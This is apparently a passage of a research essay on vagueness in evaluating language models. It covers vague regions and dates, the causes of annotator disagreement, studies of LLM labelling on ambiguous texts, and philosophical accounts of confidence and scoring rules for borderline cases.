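One way to decide where such a region lies is to ask people. Montello, Goodchild and colleagues observed in *Where's downtown?* (2003) that most research on vague concepts in information systems had concentrated on mathematics and computing. They used methods from behavioural science to find out what people mean by such terms, with downtown Santa Barbara as their example. *GeoSneakPique* (2021), which describes a tool for searching maps, notes that people differ substantially over the boundaries of Northern and Southern California, and that the extent of a region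 can depend on what someone wants to do with it. A question about a region should therefore state the purpose when it affects the answer.

A test writer can set both the core and the outer limit from outlines drawn by different people. With 20 outlines, the core might be the places that at least 18 people include, and the outer limit might enclose the places that at least two include. If all 20 had to agree on the core, one unusual outline could shrink it drastically. The thresholds of 18 and two are arbitrary, so the test writer should publish them.

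Existing maps are an easier source. *Social Construction of Urban Space* (2025), a study of rental advertisements in Chicago, notes that the city government and the property website Zillow draw the boundaries of neighbourhoods such as Humboldt Park differently. A test writer could treat the area that both maps include in a neighbourhood as its core, and the area that at least one map includes as its limit. But some advertisements for homes inside Humboldt Park's formal boundaries, mostly near the edges, place the homes in Ukrainian Village, Wicker Park or West Town. Landlords may prefer a more fashionable name, but these advertisements are still a reason to keep the core small.

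### Language models and vague place names

Tests of language models on vague places have mostly been small and have used models that have since been replaced. *ClimateSOM* (Kawakami, Cayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for exploring climate projections that has to interpret phrases such as "Southern California". Because language models are bad at drawing boundaries, the tool asks OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for a list of counties instead. Eight people who knew California each gave ten ratings of whether such lists were reasonable, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The average was 2.11, but raters disagreed more about vaguer names such as "Desert Region of California".

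With eight raters, the average is only a rough indication. It also combines two kinds of complaint, since a rater might object to a county that clearly doesn't belong or only prefer a different boundary through the doubtful area. Scoring the same lists against a core and a limit would separate the two. Kawakami and colleagues add that some regions cut across counties, so no list of whole counties fits them well.

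*Evaluating Large Language Models on Spatial Tasks* (2024) reports a single case in which the grading allowed for vagueness. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo each had to produce a link to a map of downtown San Francisco. They centred their maps on different places, and both got full marks. One of them could have failed under an answer key with one correct point and a small tolerance.

The Chicago study tested how well a model reads other people's descriptions of places. On 200 advertisements labelled by hand, a small GPT-4 model matched the human label 85% of the time, compared with 79% for a program that searched for neighbourhood names. Many of the disagreements arose because the advertisements were ambiguous. Some claim several neighbourhoods, and the human labellers found these hard too. An answer key that allowed more than one label for such advertisements would probably have raised the model's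 score.

*Geo-Alignment of Vague Cognitive Regions* (Karimi, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to represent regions such as the Levant and the Bible Belt. Earlier studies of such regions relied on surveys or social media. Using a model is much cheaper than a survey, but a test writer who took an answer key from the model's outlines would be measuring agreement with another model. The test writer would first need to check the outlines against where people say the regions are.

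### Dates and heights

Gotts and Cohn planned to extend their work to vague periods of time, and the scoring rule is easy to apply to them. Suppose an answer key gives the Renaissance a core from 1450 to 1550 and outer limits of 1300 and 1650 (the dates are only for illustration). A model that answers "When did the Renaissance begin?" with any year from 1300 to 1450 gets full marks. The answer 1480 leaves out 30 years of the core, and the answer 1250 goes 50 years beyond the limit. Dividing each error by the 100 years of the core and subtracting the result from 1 gives scores of 0.7 and 0.5.

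If the key gives only the date 1400, a grader would treat 1320 and 1480 as equally wrong because both are 80 years away, although only a start date of 1480 leaves out years that certainly belong to the period. If a model replies with a range, such as "between 1350 and 1400", the grader can check that every year in it is acceptable, but this check doesn't determine how much credit to give a narrower or wider range.

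"From what height is a man tall?" works the same way. In the running example, the core starts at 185 cm and the outer limit is 176 cm, so any answer from 176 to 185 cm is acceptable. An answer of 190 cm leaves out 5 cm of heights that are clearly tall, and an answer of 170 cm includes 6 cm of heights that are clearly not tall.

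## What disagreement between annotators shows

A developer who wants a degree of truth for "tall", or a core and an outer limit for downtown, will probably ask people. Suppose ten annotators (people who label items for a dataset) judge whether a man of 182 cm is tall, and seven say yes. Ten others guess whether the man whose record the clinic lost was at least 180 cm, and again seven say yes. Only the question about "tall" is vague, but the votes are identical, so the developer needs other evidence to distinguish the two cases.

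### Causes of disagreement

Annotators disagree for many reasons, and the reasons call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | What should remove the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Someone clicks "not tall" for a man of 200 cm | Asking the same person again |
| Missing context | "Is Malik tall?", without his age | Stating the comparison group |
| Ambiguity | "Is there a bat in the picture?" | Naming the intended sense |
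| Different knowledge | "Is a lamprey a fish?" | Supplying the facts |
| Different values | "Is this tax fair?" | Agreeing on what fairness requires |
| Vagueness | "Is a man of 182 cm tall?" | Only a decision to fix a cut-off |

If annotators still disagree after getting more information, a clearer question and a second attempt, vagueness becomes a more likely explanation. Disagreements over values can also persist after all three, but someone with firm views on taxation should give the same verdict next month, while someone judging a borderline case may not.

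Another sign of vagueness is a gradual change in the share of "yes" answers along a measurable quantity, such as height. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021) describes an experiment in which the linguist William Labov asked people to name drawings of containers. They agreed on typical cups and bowls but not on shapes in between, such as one too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup. Missing context can produce sudden jumps instead. If annotators were asked whether a man is tall, and 70% compared him with other adults while 30% compared him with basketball players, with each group using one exact cut-off, the share of "yes" answers would jump to 70% at one height and to 100% at a greater height.

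A gradual change in annotators' answers doesn't rule out ignorance, though. Suppose annotators judge from photographs whether men are at least 180 cm tall, and the errors in their height estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm. About 66% will say yes to a man of 182 cm. Égré's bell curve of thresholds for "tall" gives the same figure, even though whether a man is at least 180 cm tall has an exact answer.

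### People who reverse their own verdicts

The best-known evidence that people reverse their own judgments is from McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural categories* (1978). They asked 30 Princeton students 540 questions about category membership, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and repeated the questions in a second session. In both sessions, the students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. On in-between items such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their answers between sessions.

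A student who changes her mind about whether bookends are furniture probably hasn't learned more about bookends or changed her values. Slips don't explain why students change their answers more often for bookends than for chairs, because a student is as likely to circle the wrong answer for one as for the other. These reversals are therefore better evidence of vagueness than disagreement between students, which could come from differences in knowledge or values.

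Another 24 students had rated how typical each item was of its category. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) found that the share of "yes" answers rose smoothly with typicality across 482 items in 17 categories. Typicality accounted for about 86% of the variation in that share after a correction for differences between the category lists.

The exceptions help separate vagueness from other causes of disagreement. Hampton found 36 items whose share of "yes" answers was well above or below the curve. Lampreys got more "yes" answers than their typicality predicted, probably because people give unfamiliar things low typicality ratings. Whales got fewer "yes" answers as fish, since they look like fish but technically aren't. Refrigerators got fewer as furniture, perhaps because people thought of them as appliances. A test writer who finds an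 item far from such a curve should look for a cause of this kind before calling the item borderline.

### Whether context settles the matter

Some psychologists have argued that categories seem vague mainly because experimenters ask about them without giving a context. When asked whether a television is furniture, one person may think about how a living room looks and another about electrical sockets. If these psychologists are right, telling everyone the purpose of the classification should make people disagree less with each other and change their own answers less often.

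Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, tested this on 60 students in Chicago. One group of 20 got only the category names. Another also got technical reasons for classifying the items, such as deciding which count as furniture for tax rules, and the last got practical reasons, such as organising a department store's database. Each group judged 24 items in each of eight categories, then judged them again three to four weeks later.

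| Purpose given | Answers that differed from the majority | Answers unchanged on retest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | About 90% |
| Technical | 18.0% | 89% |
| Practical | 17.1% | 91% |

The differences in the table are too small to count as an effect. Context did help with tools in the department store, where disagreement fell from 21% to 17%, probably because students could picture which department sold what. In a follow-up, other students explained the scenario aloud before they began, and those given technical purposes disagreed more than in the original study. Missing context can cause disagreement, as Malik's height shows, but it doesn't explain most of it for these categories. A test writer can't count on removing borderline cases by adding a sentence about the purpose.

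### Whether an "unsure" option helps

If people know which cases are unclear, they should answer more consistently when they can mark a case as unclear. Hampton, Aina and colleagues tested this in *The Rumsfeld Effect* (2012). They gave 32 students 150 statements about general knowledge, category membership and the students' own lives, then gave them the same statements a week later. Half the students had to answer true or false. The others were told to choose true or false only if they were completely sure, and otherwise to choose "not 100% sure either way".

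With the extra option, students' consistency rose from 82% to 90% on general knowledge, but went from 82% to 81% on category membership. To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how reliably students separated "definitely true" from everything else, and "definitely false" from everything else. Students who were unsure about a general knowledge statement gave the same answer a week later about 80% of the time, compared with about half the time for category statements. A larger experiment with 62 students and 132 category items again found no benefit. Consistency was 83.2% without the option and 83.6% with it.

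So people seem to know fairly reliably which facts they don't know, but not which cases are borderline. This fits the idea that "borderline" is itself vague, since deciding whether an olive is clearly a fruit is no easier than deciding whether it is a fruit. Developers could use this difference to tell unknown answers from vague questions, by asking each question with and without an "unsure" option and checking whether the option makes answers more consistent. But a lack of improvement doesn't always mean that a question is vague, because the option also didn't help with statements about people's own lives or, in a later experiment, their moral beliefs and aspirations. The students also didn't have an option that said "it's a borderline case", which might work differently from one about how sure they were.

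A retest also shows how much of a split comes from annotators changing their answers. Suppose 70% of annotators call a 182 cm man "tall". If every annotator keeps to a personal cut-off, nobody changes their answer on the retest. If everyone instead picks one of the ten cut-offs at random each time, the chance of giving the same answer twice is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. One round of voting can't distinguish the two groups.

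In the larger experiment by Hampton and colleagues, 58% of answers said that chess is not a sport. When people were asked again, 83% of answers stayed the same. That is between the 51% or so expected if people decided afresh each time and the 100% expected if they never changed their answer. Most people had an opinion about chess and kept it. Some may think a sport requires physical effort, while others think skill is enough. That split is closer to a disagreement over what "sport" means than to hesitation over a few centimetres of height.

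### Colours shown in order

Verdicts on borderline cases can also depend on what people saw just before. In *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013) had people categorise coloured squares that changed gradually from one colour to another, such as from green to blue. People who started from green stopped saying "green" at shades that people who started from blue were already calling green. This effect, called enhanced contrast, is the opposite of hysteresis, in which people keep using the first word for longer than they otherwise would. It appeared when people used colour words but not when they matched colours, so it probably has to do with the words rather than eyesight.

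The researchers explain it by distinguishing between strict and loose senses of colour words. A borderline square is both green and blue in the loose sense, and neither in the strict sense. Alxatib and Pelletier used much the same distinction to explain why people accept "tall and not tall". The result is evidence against using Williams's rule to predict what speakers do, since under that rule someone who has called a long run of patches red will probably call the next one red too.

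Developers should show items to annotators in varied orders. Annotators who judge heights from 200 cm downwards might vote differently on a man of 182 cm than annotators who start at 150 cm, and neither set of votes would be more correct.

### From noise to information

Developers of language datasets long treated disagreement as noise and kept only the majority's label. In 2015, Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement between annotators often reflects ambiguity in the material, or several valid readings of it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreements often persisted when they collected more ratings or gave annotators more context. The later ChaosNLI dataset has 100 labels per item for questions of this kind, so researchers could compare a model's answers with the whole spread of human ones. In 2022, Barbara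 Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for differences that are not simply mistakes.

The term covers every cause in the table at the start of this section except slips, so a dataset that keeps all its annotators' labels still doesn't show which questions are vague.

### Language models and the texts that divide people

Recent studies have examined whether language models have trouble with the same items as people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no labelling task, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. All three researchers labelled every text without discussing it, and 13 language models labelled the same texts using the same written instructions, known as a codebook.

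They then held out one person's labels at a time and compared the models with that person. They called a text "clear" if the other two people agreed and "ambiguous" if they disagreed for any reason.

| Studies | Models' agreement on clear texts | Models' agreement on ambiguous texts |
|---|---|---|
| The seven on which people agreed more | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| The seven on which people agreed less | 0.81 | 0.65 |

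No model could do very well on the texts that divided people. If readers split evenly over a text, any answer will match a randomly chosen reader only half the time. If they split two to one, a model that always sides with the majority will match two thirds of them, so an agreement of 0.66 is about what that model would get on such texts. If one person's labels served as the answer key, a grader would count about a third of that model's answers as errors.

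The models also disagreed with each other more often over these texts. In the seven studies with more human agreement, two randomly drawn models gave different labels about 8% of the time when all three people agreed and 25% of the time when they didn't. Isolated mistakes are unlikely to produce this pattern, since different annotators would make them on different texts. But ambiguity, vagueness and gaps in the codebook could all make the same texts hard for everyone.

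Nakamura and colleagues tested how much the codebook mattered by rewriting one with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between the three annotators rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Much of the original disagreement evidently came from the instructions. But the original question may still have been vague, because a new rule can also remove disagreement by replacing a vague question with an exact one.

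Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, warn of a similar effect in an analysis of 1,260 public comments on a proposed American rule about what food shops must stock. When four language models had to sort the comments into 17 categories drawn up by experts, their deepest disagreements over the main argument disappeared. Najera and colleagues conclude that the categories suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. In another test, the models and one human annotator labelled 40 comments, saw others' labels, and could revise their own. The human annotator often proposed a reading that none of the models had. One person can't show whether disagreement generally survives discussion, but the result suggests that seeing other answers can lead to new ones instead of agreement.

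### Categories finer than experts can apply

Disagreement can also arise because an answer key draws finer distinctions than people can apply. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, studied a test in which a model picks which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Model answers conflicted with the stored answer on 363 of the 4,917 items, so three professional lexicographers judged those items independently.

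| Lexicographers' verdict | Items |
|---|---|
| All three chose the same sense | 124 |
| Two of the three chose the same sense | 183 |
| All three disagreed | 29 |
| At least two could not answer | 27 |

In 211 cases, at least two of the three lexicographers chose the same sense, and it differed from the one in the key. For example, the key wrongly defined "the past week" in one sentence as seven days starting on a Sunday, while all three lexicographers chose "any period of seven consecutive days". Correcting the key changed 190 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from wrong to right, and only five from right to wrong.

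Other disagreements came from senses that are hard to tell apart. The dictionary, WordNet, has separate senses of "restrict" for placing restrictions on something and for placing limits on it. On the hardest items, the lexicographers' agreement was only 0.54 on a scale like the one above. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, the experts agreed more with each other and the models agreed more with the experts. A top model's agreement with the experts was then within the range of the experts' agreement with each other. With the finer senses, it had been clearly lower.

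The items were chosen because models disputed them, so these figures don't describe ordinary sentences. They do suggest a remedy for vague questions, which is to accept two neighbouring answers when a grader can't defend a boundary between them. But the test then no longer measures whether a model can tell those answers apart. If "tall" and "borderline" both counted as correct for every man of 176 cm or more, the answer key would be easier to defend, but a model could call a man of 200 cm borderline without losing a mark.

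### Whether seeing the picture settles it

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether annotators would disagree less if they were given different evidence. Annotators read the caption of a photograph and then a second sentence, and said whether the caption showed the sentence to be true, showed it to be false, or left it open. They later judged the same sentence from the photograph alone. Each of the 225 sentences had the same five annotators both times.

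When annotators saw a photograph instead of a caption, disagreement fell for 63 sentences and rose for 85, with no clear change on average. The photograph showed many things the caption left out, but it may have raised new questions of interpretation as well as answering old ones. The result therefore doesn't show that the disagreements would persist however much information annotators had, as they would if the sentences were vague.

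The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. With captions, the average was 5.39 for sentences on which all five agreed and 4.67 for those that split them three to two. Annotators who saw a case as borderline would presumably have rated their confidence lower than 4.67. I think the figures fit better with annotators reading a sentence in different ways, each fairly confident of their own reading, as Riedler and colleagues also suggest. They also compared the reasons annotators gave for sentences where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 157 of 850 comparisons, an annotator kept the same label but changed the reason for it, so annotators can change their interpretation without changing their label.

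### What five votes can show

Five annotators are too few to measure disagreement on a single item. Suppose a question truly splits people 70 to 30, as "Is a man of 182 cm tall?" would if their cut-offs matched the running example. The chance that five randomly chosen annotators all give the same answer is

0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ = 0.168 + 0.002 = 0.17.

About one such question in six would therefore look perfectly clear. For about as many, most of the five annotators would say "no" even though most people would say "yes".

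| Annotators | Chance that all agree | Chance that most say "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 22% |
| 5 | 17% | 16% |
| 11 | 2% | 8% |

Clear questions can look disputed too, because annotators slip. Suppose a test has 80 clear questions, on which each annotator gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, and 20 borderline ones that split people 70 to 30. With five annotators, the expected results are roughly as follows:

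| Votes | Clear questions | Borderline questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 62 | 3 |
| 4 to 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 to 2 | 2 | 9 |

Two-thirds of the questions with a single dissenter are clear ones on which someone made a mistake. A developer who kept only unanimous questions would throw out 18 good ones and still keep three borderline ones. A three-to-two split is a better sign that a question is borderline, but fewer than half of the borderline questions split that way. A cheap improvement is to start with five votes and collect more on any question that isn't unanimous. Asking the original annotators again also helps, because someone who makes mistakes 5% of the time will seldom make one twice on the same question.

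### What an answer key built from votes can claim

If 70 of 100 annotators who know that a man is 182 cm call him tall, an answer key can include the claim that about 70% of people like these annotators would call him tall if asked in the same way. The claim may go out of date. *Annotation Uncertainty in the Context of Grammatical Change* (2021) points out that a language's categories change through many small steps, so how well something fits a category can change too.

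A majority for "yes" doesn't make "yes" the right answer or show that the minority has misunderstood the word. The votes also don't establish that the man is tall to degree 0.7, unless the developer accepts Halpern's reading of degrees as shares of speakers and has ruled out the other causes of disagreement. Letting annotators mark every answer they consider reasonable would record more of what they think than asking for a yes or no.

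A developer who keeps every annotator's vote can at least treat disputed questions differently from clear ones. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, did this with 300 TikTok posts that people had labelled in five ways. Annotators largely agreed on whether a post was political or concerned the German state of Saxony, so the researchers scored models against the majority label. Annotators agreed much less on whether a post was intolerant or entertaining, so for those questions the researchers compared the models' answers with the share of annotators who said yes. On intolerance, a medium-sized version of Google's Gemma 3 came closer to the human shares than the largest version, with an average squared error of 0.17 against 0.31, a difference that scoring against the majority label could easily have hidden.

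However, Ruiz and colleagues sorted whole questions rather than individual posts. Some posts are plainly intolerant even though annotators often disagree about intolerance, just as a man of 200 cm is plainly tall. For vague words, sorting case by case makes more sense, but it requires more votes on each case.

Nakamura and colleagues propose a way to report results without choosing a label for disputed texts. To estimate how many texts in a collection are about taxes, a researcher counts every disputed text first as "no" and then as "yes", and reports the range between the two totals. A grader could report a model's accuracy the same way. Suppose 20 of 100 questions are borderline and a model gets 72 of the other 80 right. Its accuracy is 90% on the clear questions and between 72% and 92% on the whole test, depending on how the grader marks the borderline ones.

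## What confidence a model should state in a borderline case

A grader can also ask a model how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that a man of 182 cm is tall. The model should answer 0.7 for the man whose record the clinic lost. The man of 182 cm reaches seven of the ten cut-offs for "tall", but philosophers disagree about whether the model should also answer 0.7 for him, and one view is that it should answer 0.

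### The expected degree of truth

Nicholas Smith, who defends degrees of truth, holds that confidence in a statement should equal its expected degree of truth. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, sets out his account before criticising it. Someone who knows a man's height should believe "he is tall" exactly as far as it is true. Someone who doesn't should average over the heights he might have. Suppose a model knows only that a man is either 178 or 184 cm tall, and that the two heights are equally likely. With shares of cut-offs as degrees, "he is tall" is true to degree 0.3 at 178 cm and 0.9 at 184 cm, so the model should state

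0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6.

For a statement with no vagueness, every degree is 0 or 1 and the formula gives an ordinary probability.

Smith wants a single number because people have to act on their beliefs. A woman may be unsure whether a dog called Fido is dangerous, because she knows little about him, because "dangerous" is vague, or both. Whatever the reason, she can't both back away slowly and run off screaming when he barks.

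Keefe objects that Smith's formula ignores differences in how people use vague words. Bob and Cam both know how tall Tek is, but Bob applies the word "tall" to shorter people than Cam does. It seems natural to say that Bob is more confident than Cam that Tek is tall. But Smith's formula gives them the same confidence, because Tek's height determines how true it is that he is tall, and both of them know his height.

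This criticism is hard to answer when it is aimed at a theory of what people believe. It matters less to a grader, who only needs a target to score answers against. Keefe allows that a degree theorist could describe Bob and Cam as aiming at the right degree and missing it by different amounts, and a scoring rule measures those amounts. The grader then has to supply the right degree, which in the running example comes from stipulated cut-offs.

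Keefe also argues that the merged number is a poor guide to action. Smith thinks nobody should bet on a borderline statement, since nobody could settle the bet. A confidence of 0.6 that a hidden card is red is a good reason to accept an even bet, but a confidence of 0.6 that a man of 181 cm is tall isn't. Desires can be just as complicated, since someone who wants coffee may not want a drink halfway between coffee and tea at all. Keefe concludes that the merged number is little use to anyone who doesn't know what went into it.

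### Low confidence in both the statement and its denial

Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, starts from the idea that speculating about a question with no determinate answer is misguided. He proposes that confidence in a statement should equal the probability that it is determinately true. A man of 182 cm reaches only some of the ten cut-offs, so a model that knows his height should have confidence 0 that he is tall and confidence 0 that he isn't. It should still be certain that he is either tall or not tall, because Field keeps classical logic.

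When a model is unsure of a man's height, the confidence it states should depend on how probable it thinks each height is. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that he is 190 cm, a 20% chance that he is 170 cm and a 30% chance that he is 182 cm, it should state 0.5 for "tall" and 0.2 for "not tall". The remaining 0.3 is the probability that he is a borderline case. For the man with the lost record, the two numbers are 0.7 and 0.3, which leaves no probability for a borderline case.

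A grader who asks about both the statement and its denial can thus see how much of a model's doubt comes from vagueness. But if the grader asks only whether the man is tall, the model gives the same 0 for 184 cm as for 150 cm, and most users would read that 0 as a firm "no". Field's numbers also don't distinguish a man who just misses being clearly tall from one who is barely tall enough to be borderline.

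### A separate kind of partial belief

Schiffer, who thinks nobody can know a borderline statement to be true, distinguishes two kinds of partial belief. The ordinary kind expresses uncertainty and obeys the rules of probability. The vagueness-related kind expresses ambivalence, a pull towards both answers, and obeys other rules. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, illustrates the difference with two coins. If both are fair, someone should believe to degree 0.25 that the first will land heads and the second tails. Now suppose the first coin is borderline shiny and the second borderline old, and she half-believes each of these things. It doesn't seem irrational for her also to half-believe that the first is shiny and the second is old. (The share of cut-offs gives 0.25 here if the cut-offs for "shiny" and "old" vary independently, so anyone who shares this intuition has a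 reason to doubt the share.)

MacFarlane finds Schiffer's idea compelling but his rules unfinished. Schiffer requires a person's degrees of ordinary and vagueness-related belief in a statement and its denial to add up to 1. MacFarlane applies the rules to "Frank is bald and Mary is tall" for someone who is unsure how many hairs Frank has and how tall Mary is, and the four degrees add up to only 0.97. Until someone repairs the rules, a grader can use Schiffer's distinction for simple statements but not for compound ones.

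The three accounts give different answers about men for whom the expected degree of truth is always 0.6:

| What the model knows about the man | Smith, "tall" | Field, "tall" and "not tall" | Schiffer, "tall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is 181 cm | 0.6 | 0 and 0 | 0.6, vagueness-related |
| He is 178 or 184 cm, with equal chances | 0.6 | 0 and 0 | 0.6, vagueness-related |
| He is 190 cm (60% chance) or 170 cm (40%) | 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6, ordinary |

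Smith gives the same number for all three men. Field and Schiffer treat the last man differently, but they give the same answer for a man of known height and a man who could be either of two heights, as long as both heights are borderline.

### Williams's accuracy argument

Much of this disagreement about confidence comes from disagreement about truth. Williams (2012), in *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics*, extends a 1998 argument by the philosopher James M. Joyce. Joyce measured how far a person's confidence is from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. He showed that if someone's confidence levels break the rules of probability, another set is closer to the truth whatever the truth turns out to be.

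For example, suppose a model states 0.7 that the man with the lost record was at least 180 cm and 0.5 that he wasn't. Taking 0.1 off each number gives 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1 as they should. If the record shows that he was at least 180 cm, the total squared error falls from 0.34 to 0.32. If it shows that he wasn't, the error falls from 0.74 to 0.72. The second pair is better either way, so there is no good reason to keep the first.

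Bradley (2017), in *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls*, explains why this argument extends to other theories of truth. It shows that rational confidence has to lie "in between" the possible truth values, and it doesn't depend on what those values are. If a man is either 178 or 184 cm, the possible degrees of truth for "he is tall" are 0.3 and 0.9. A model that states 0.95 would do better with 0.9 at either height. In general, rational confidence is a weighted average:

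confidence in A = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × truth value of A in it).

The truth value here is the confidence that someone who knew everything would have in A. Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, shows that people who accept the same cut-offs can still disagree about this number. For a man of 182 cm, the possibilities are as follows:

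| What makes a statement true | Truth value of "tall" | Truth value of "not tall" |
|---|---|---|
| It holds on every cut-off | 0 | 0 |
| It holds on at least one cut-off | 1 | 1 |
| It is as true as its share of cut-offs | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| It holds on the one correct cut-off, but it is indeterminate which that is | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |

The first row gives Field's numbers and the third gives Smith's. If a grader scores a stated confidence by its squared distance from the truth value, the best answer is 0 under the first row, 1 under the second and 0.7 under the third. The grader therefore can't choose a target confidence before choosing a theory of truth. Williams's argument doesn't help in choosing the theory, because it works equally well for every row.

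Some theories give no correct confidence to aim for. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, mentions Tim Maudlin's treatment of semantic paradoxes, in which the status between true and false gives no guidance about what to believe. If a theory of vagueness worked the same way, no stated confidence would be right or wrong for the 182 cm man.

### Four ways to apply the Brier score

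Suppose the grader accepts the ten cut-offs but doesn't want to decide which, if any, is correct. A model states confidence q that the man of 182 cm is tall. Its Brier score is (1 − q)² under the seven cut-offs he reaches and q² under the other three. The average over all ten is (q − 0.7)² + 0.21, the same formula as for the man with the lost record.

Lower scores are better. If the grader compares q directly with the degree 0.7, the score is (q − 0.7)². The worst-case score is the larger of (1 − q)² and q², which is smallest when q is 0.5. The best-case score is the smaller of the two, which is 0 when q is 0 or 1.

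| Stated confidence | Average over cut-offs | Against the degree 0.7 | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |

The worst-case rule, which gave both "yes" and "no" a score of zero, now favours a confidence of 0.5 for every borderline man, whether he is 177 or 184 cm. A model trained on it would learn to recognise borderline cases but not to rank them. The best-case rule, which accepted either "yes" or "no", rewards complete certainty in either direction, so a model would learn to be most confident in borderline cases, where the meaning of the word least justifies it.

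Under both the average and the degree, 0.7 is the best answer, and the two scores differ only by the constant 0.21. The constant makes no difference when a grader compares two models on the same question, and it doesn't affect which answer a model learns to give in training. It does matter when the questions differ. Suppose a test covers eleven men, one at each whole centimetre from 175 to 185. A model that states the exact share of cut-offs for every man gets a mean score of 0.15, while a model that answers a test of clear cases perfectly gets 0. Someone comparing the two results would conclude that the first model made mistakes.

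The constant can also lead a model to avoid vague questions. If abstaining carries a fixed penalty of 0.20, the model scores better by abstaining than by stating 0.7, even though no other number would be more accurate.

A penalty of 0.21 is fair for the man with the lost record, because a model that found the record could score 0. The man of 182 cm gets the same penalty, but learning more about him would not reduce it, so the averaged score treats vagueness as if it were error.

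The example of the man who is either 178 or 184 cm shows how to separate the penalty for not knowing his height from the penalty for vagueness. Averaged over both heights and all ten cut-offs, the expected score for a stated confidence of q is (q − 0.6)² + 0.24. Of the 0.24, measuring the man would remove 0.09, the average squared distance of the degrees at the two heights (0.3 and 0.9) from 0.6. The remaining 0.15 is the average of the vagueness penalties at the two heights, 0.21 and 0.09. If the grader scores against the degree at the man's real height, the expected score is (q − 0.6)² + 0.09, so the model is penalized only for not knowing his height.

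### Reporting the facts and the cut-offs separately

Scoring against the degree removes the unfair penalty, but a single number still doesn't show where a model's doubt comes from. A possible remedy is to ask for both the probability of each possible height and the share of cut-offs the man would reach at that height. For the man of 181 cm, the model would state his height with certainty and give a share of 0.6. For the second man, it would give 178 and 184 cm equal chances, with shares of 0.3 and 0.9. For the third, it would give a 60% chance of 190 cm and a 40% chance of 170 cm, with shares of 1 and 0. The three reports differ, although the merged number is 0.6 each time.

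A grader can score the first part with the Brier score once someone has measured the man, and the second by its squared distance from the shares in the answer key. Scoring the parts separately catches errors that cancel out in a single number. Suppose a model has the meaning of "tall" backwards and gives shares of 0.9 at 178 cm and 0.3 at 184 cm. Its merged confidence is still 0.6, which is correct. In the two-part report, its chances for the two heights are right, but each share is off by 0.6, for a squared error of 0.36.

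The remedy works less well for words that depend on many facts. Whether someone is bald depends on how many hairs he has, how long they are and where they grow, and a model can't list every combination. For "a good restaurant", people don't agree on which facts count. In such cases, the model could say how sure it is of the main facts and give one share based on its best guess about the rest.

The second part is also only as reliable as the key. If the key gives more weight to the cut-offs in the middle and has a share of 0.8 for the man of 182 cm, a model that gives 0.7 loses 0.01. In training, that small penalty would teach the model the developer's weights. Keefe would object to demanding an exact share, since she thinks people may reasonably doubt, half-believe or decline to judge a borderline statement. She allows that the share of admissible sharpenings can sometimes be useful for modelling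 beliefs. For users, a model could put the report in words: "He's 178 or 184 cm, I can't tell which. Most people wouldn't call him tall at 178, but most would at 184." That wording makes a claim about speakers, though, so the developer would need to check it against a survey.

### Why ranges are hard to score

A model might state a range. "Between 0.7 and 0.8" would be a sensible reply about the man of 182 cm, since his share depends on how the cut-offs are weighted. If the key also stores a range, the grader can compare the end points of the two ranges. A range is much harder to score when it is for the probability of something with a single yes-or-no outcome, such as what the clinic's lost record shows.

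Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that no ordinary scoring rule is strictly proper for ranges of probabilities. By their definition, a rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who reports her real range does at least as well as with any other report, whichever probability in the range is correct, and does better for at least one of those probabilities. Seidenfeld and colleagues published a similar result in 2012.

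A scoring rule that accepts ranges of probability and never penalises honesty has to score every report alike, which makes it useless. For example, a forecaster who has no idea what the record shows would honestly report "0 to 1". To avoid penalising her, the rule must score "0 to 1" at least as well as "0.7" whether the record shows yes or no. Another forecaster is sure that the probability is exactly 0.7, so the rule must give him at least as good an expected score for "0.7" as for "0 to 1". Both conditions hold only if the two reports always get the same score, and the same reasoning applies to other reports.

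Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. She has some way of turning a range into a decision, such as taking the midpoint. If she announced it in advance, a forecaster whose range was 0.6 to 0.8 could report the single number 0.7 and do just as well. She therefore announces only the probability that she will use each of several ways of weighting the range, and picks one after she receives the report.

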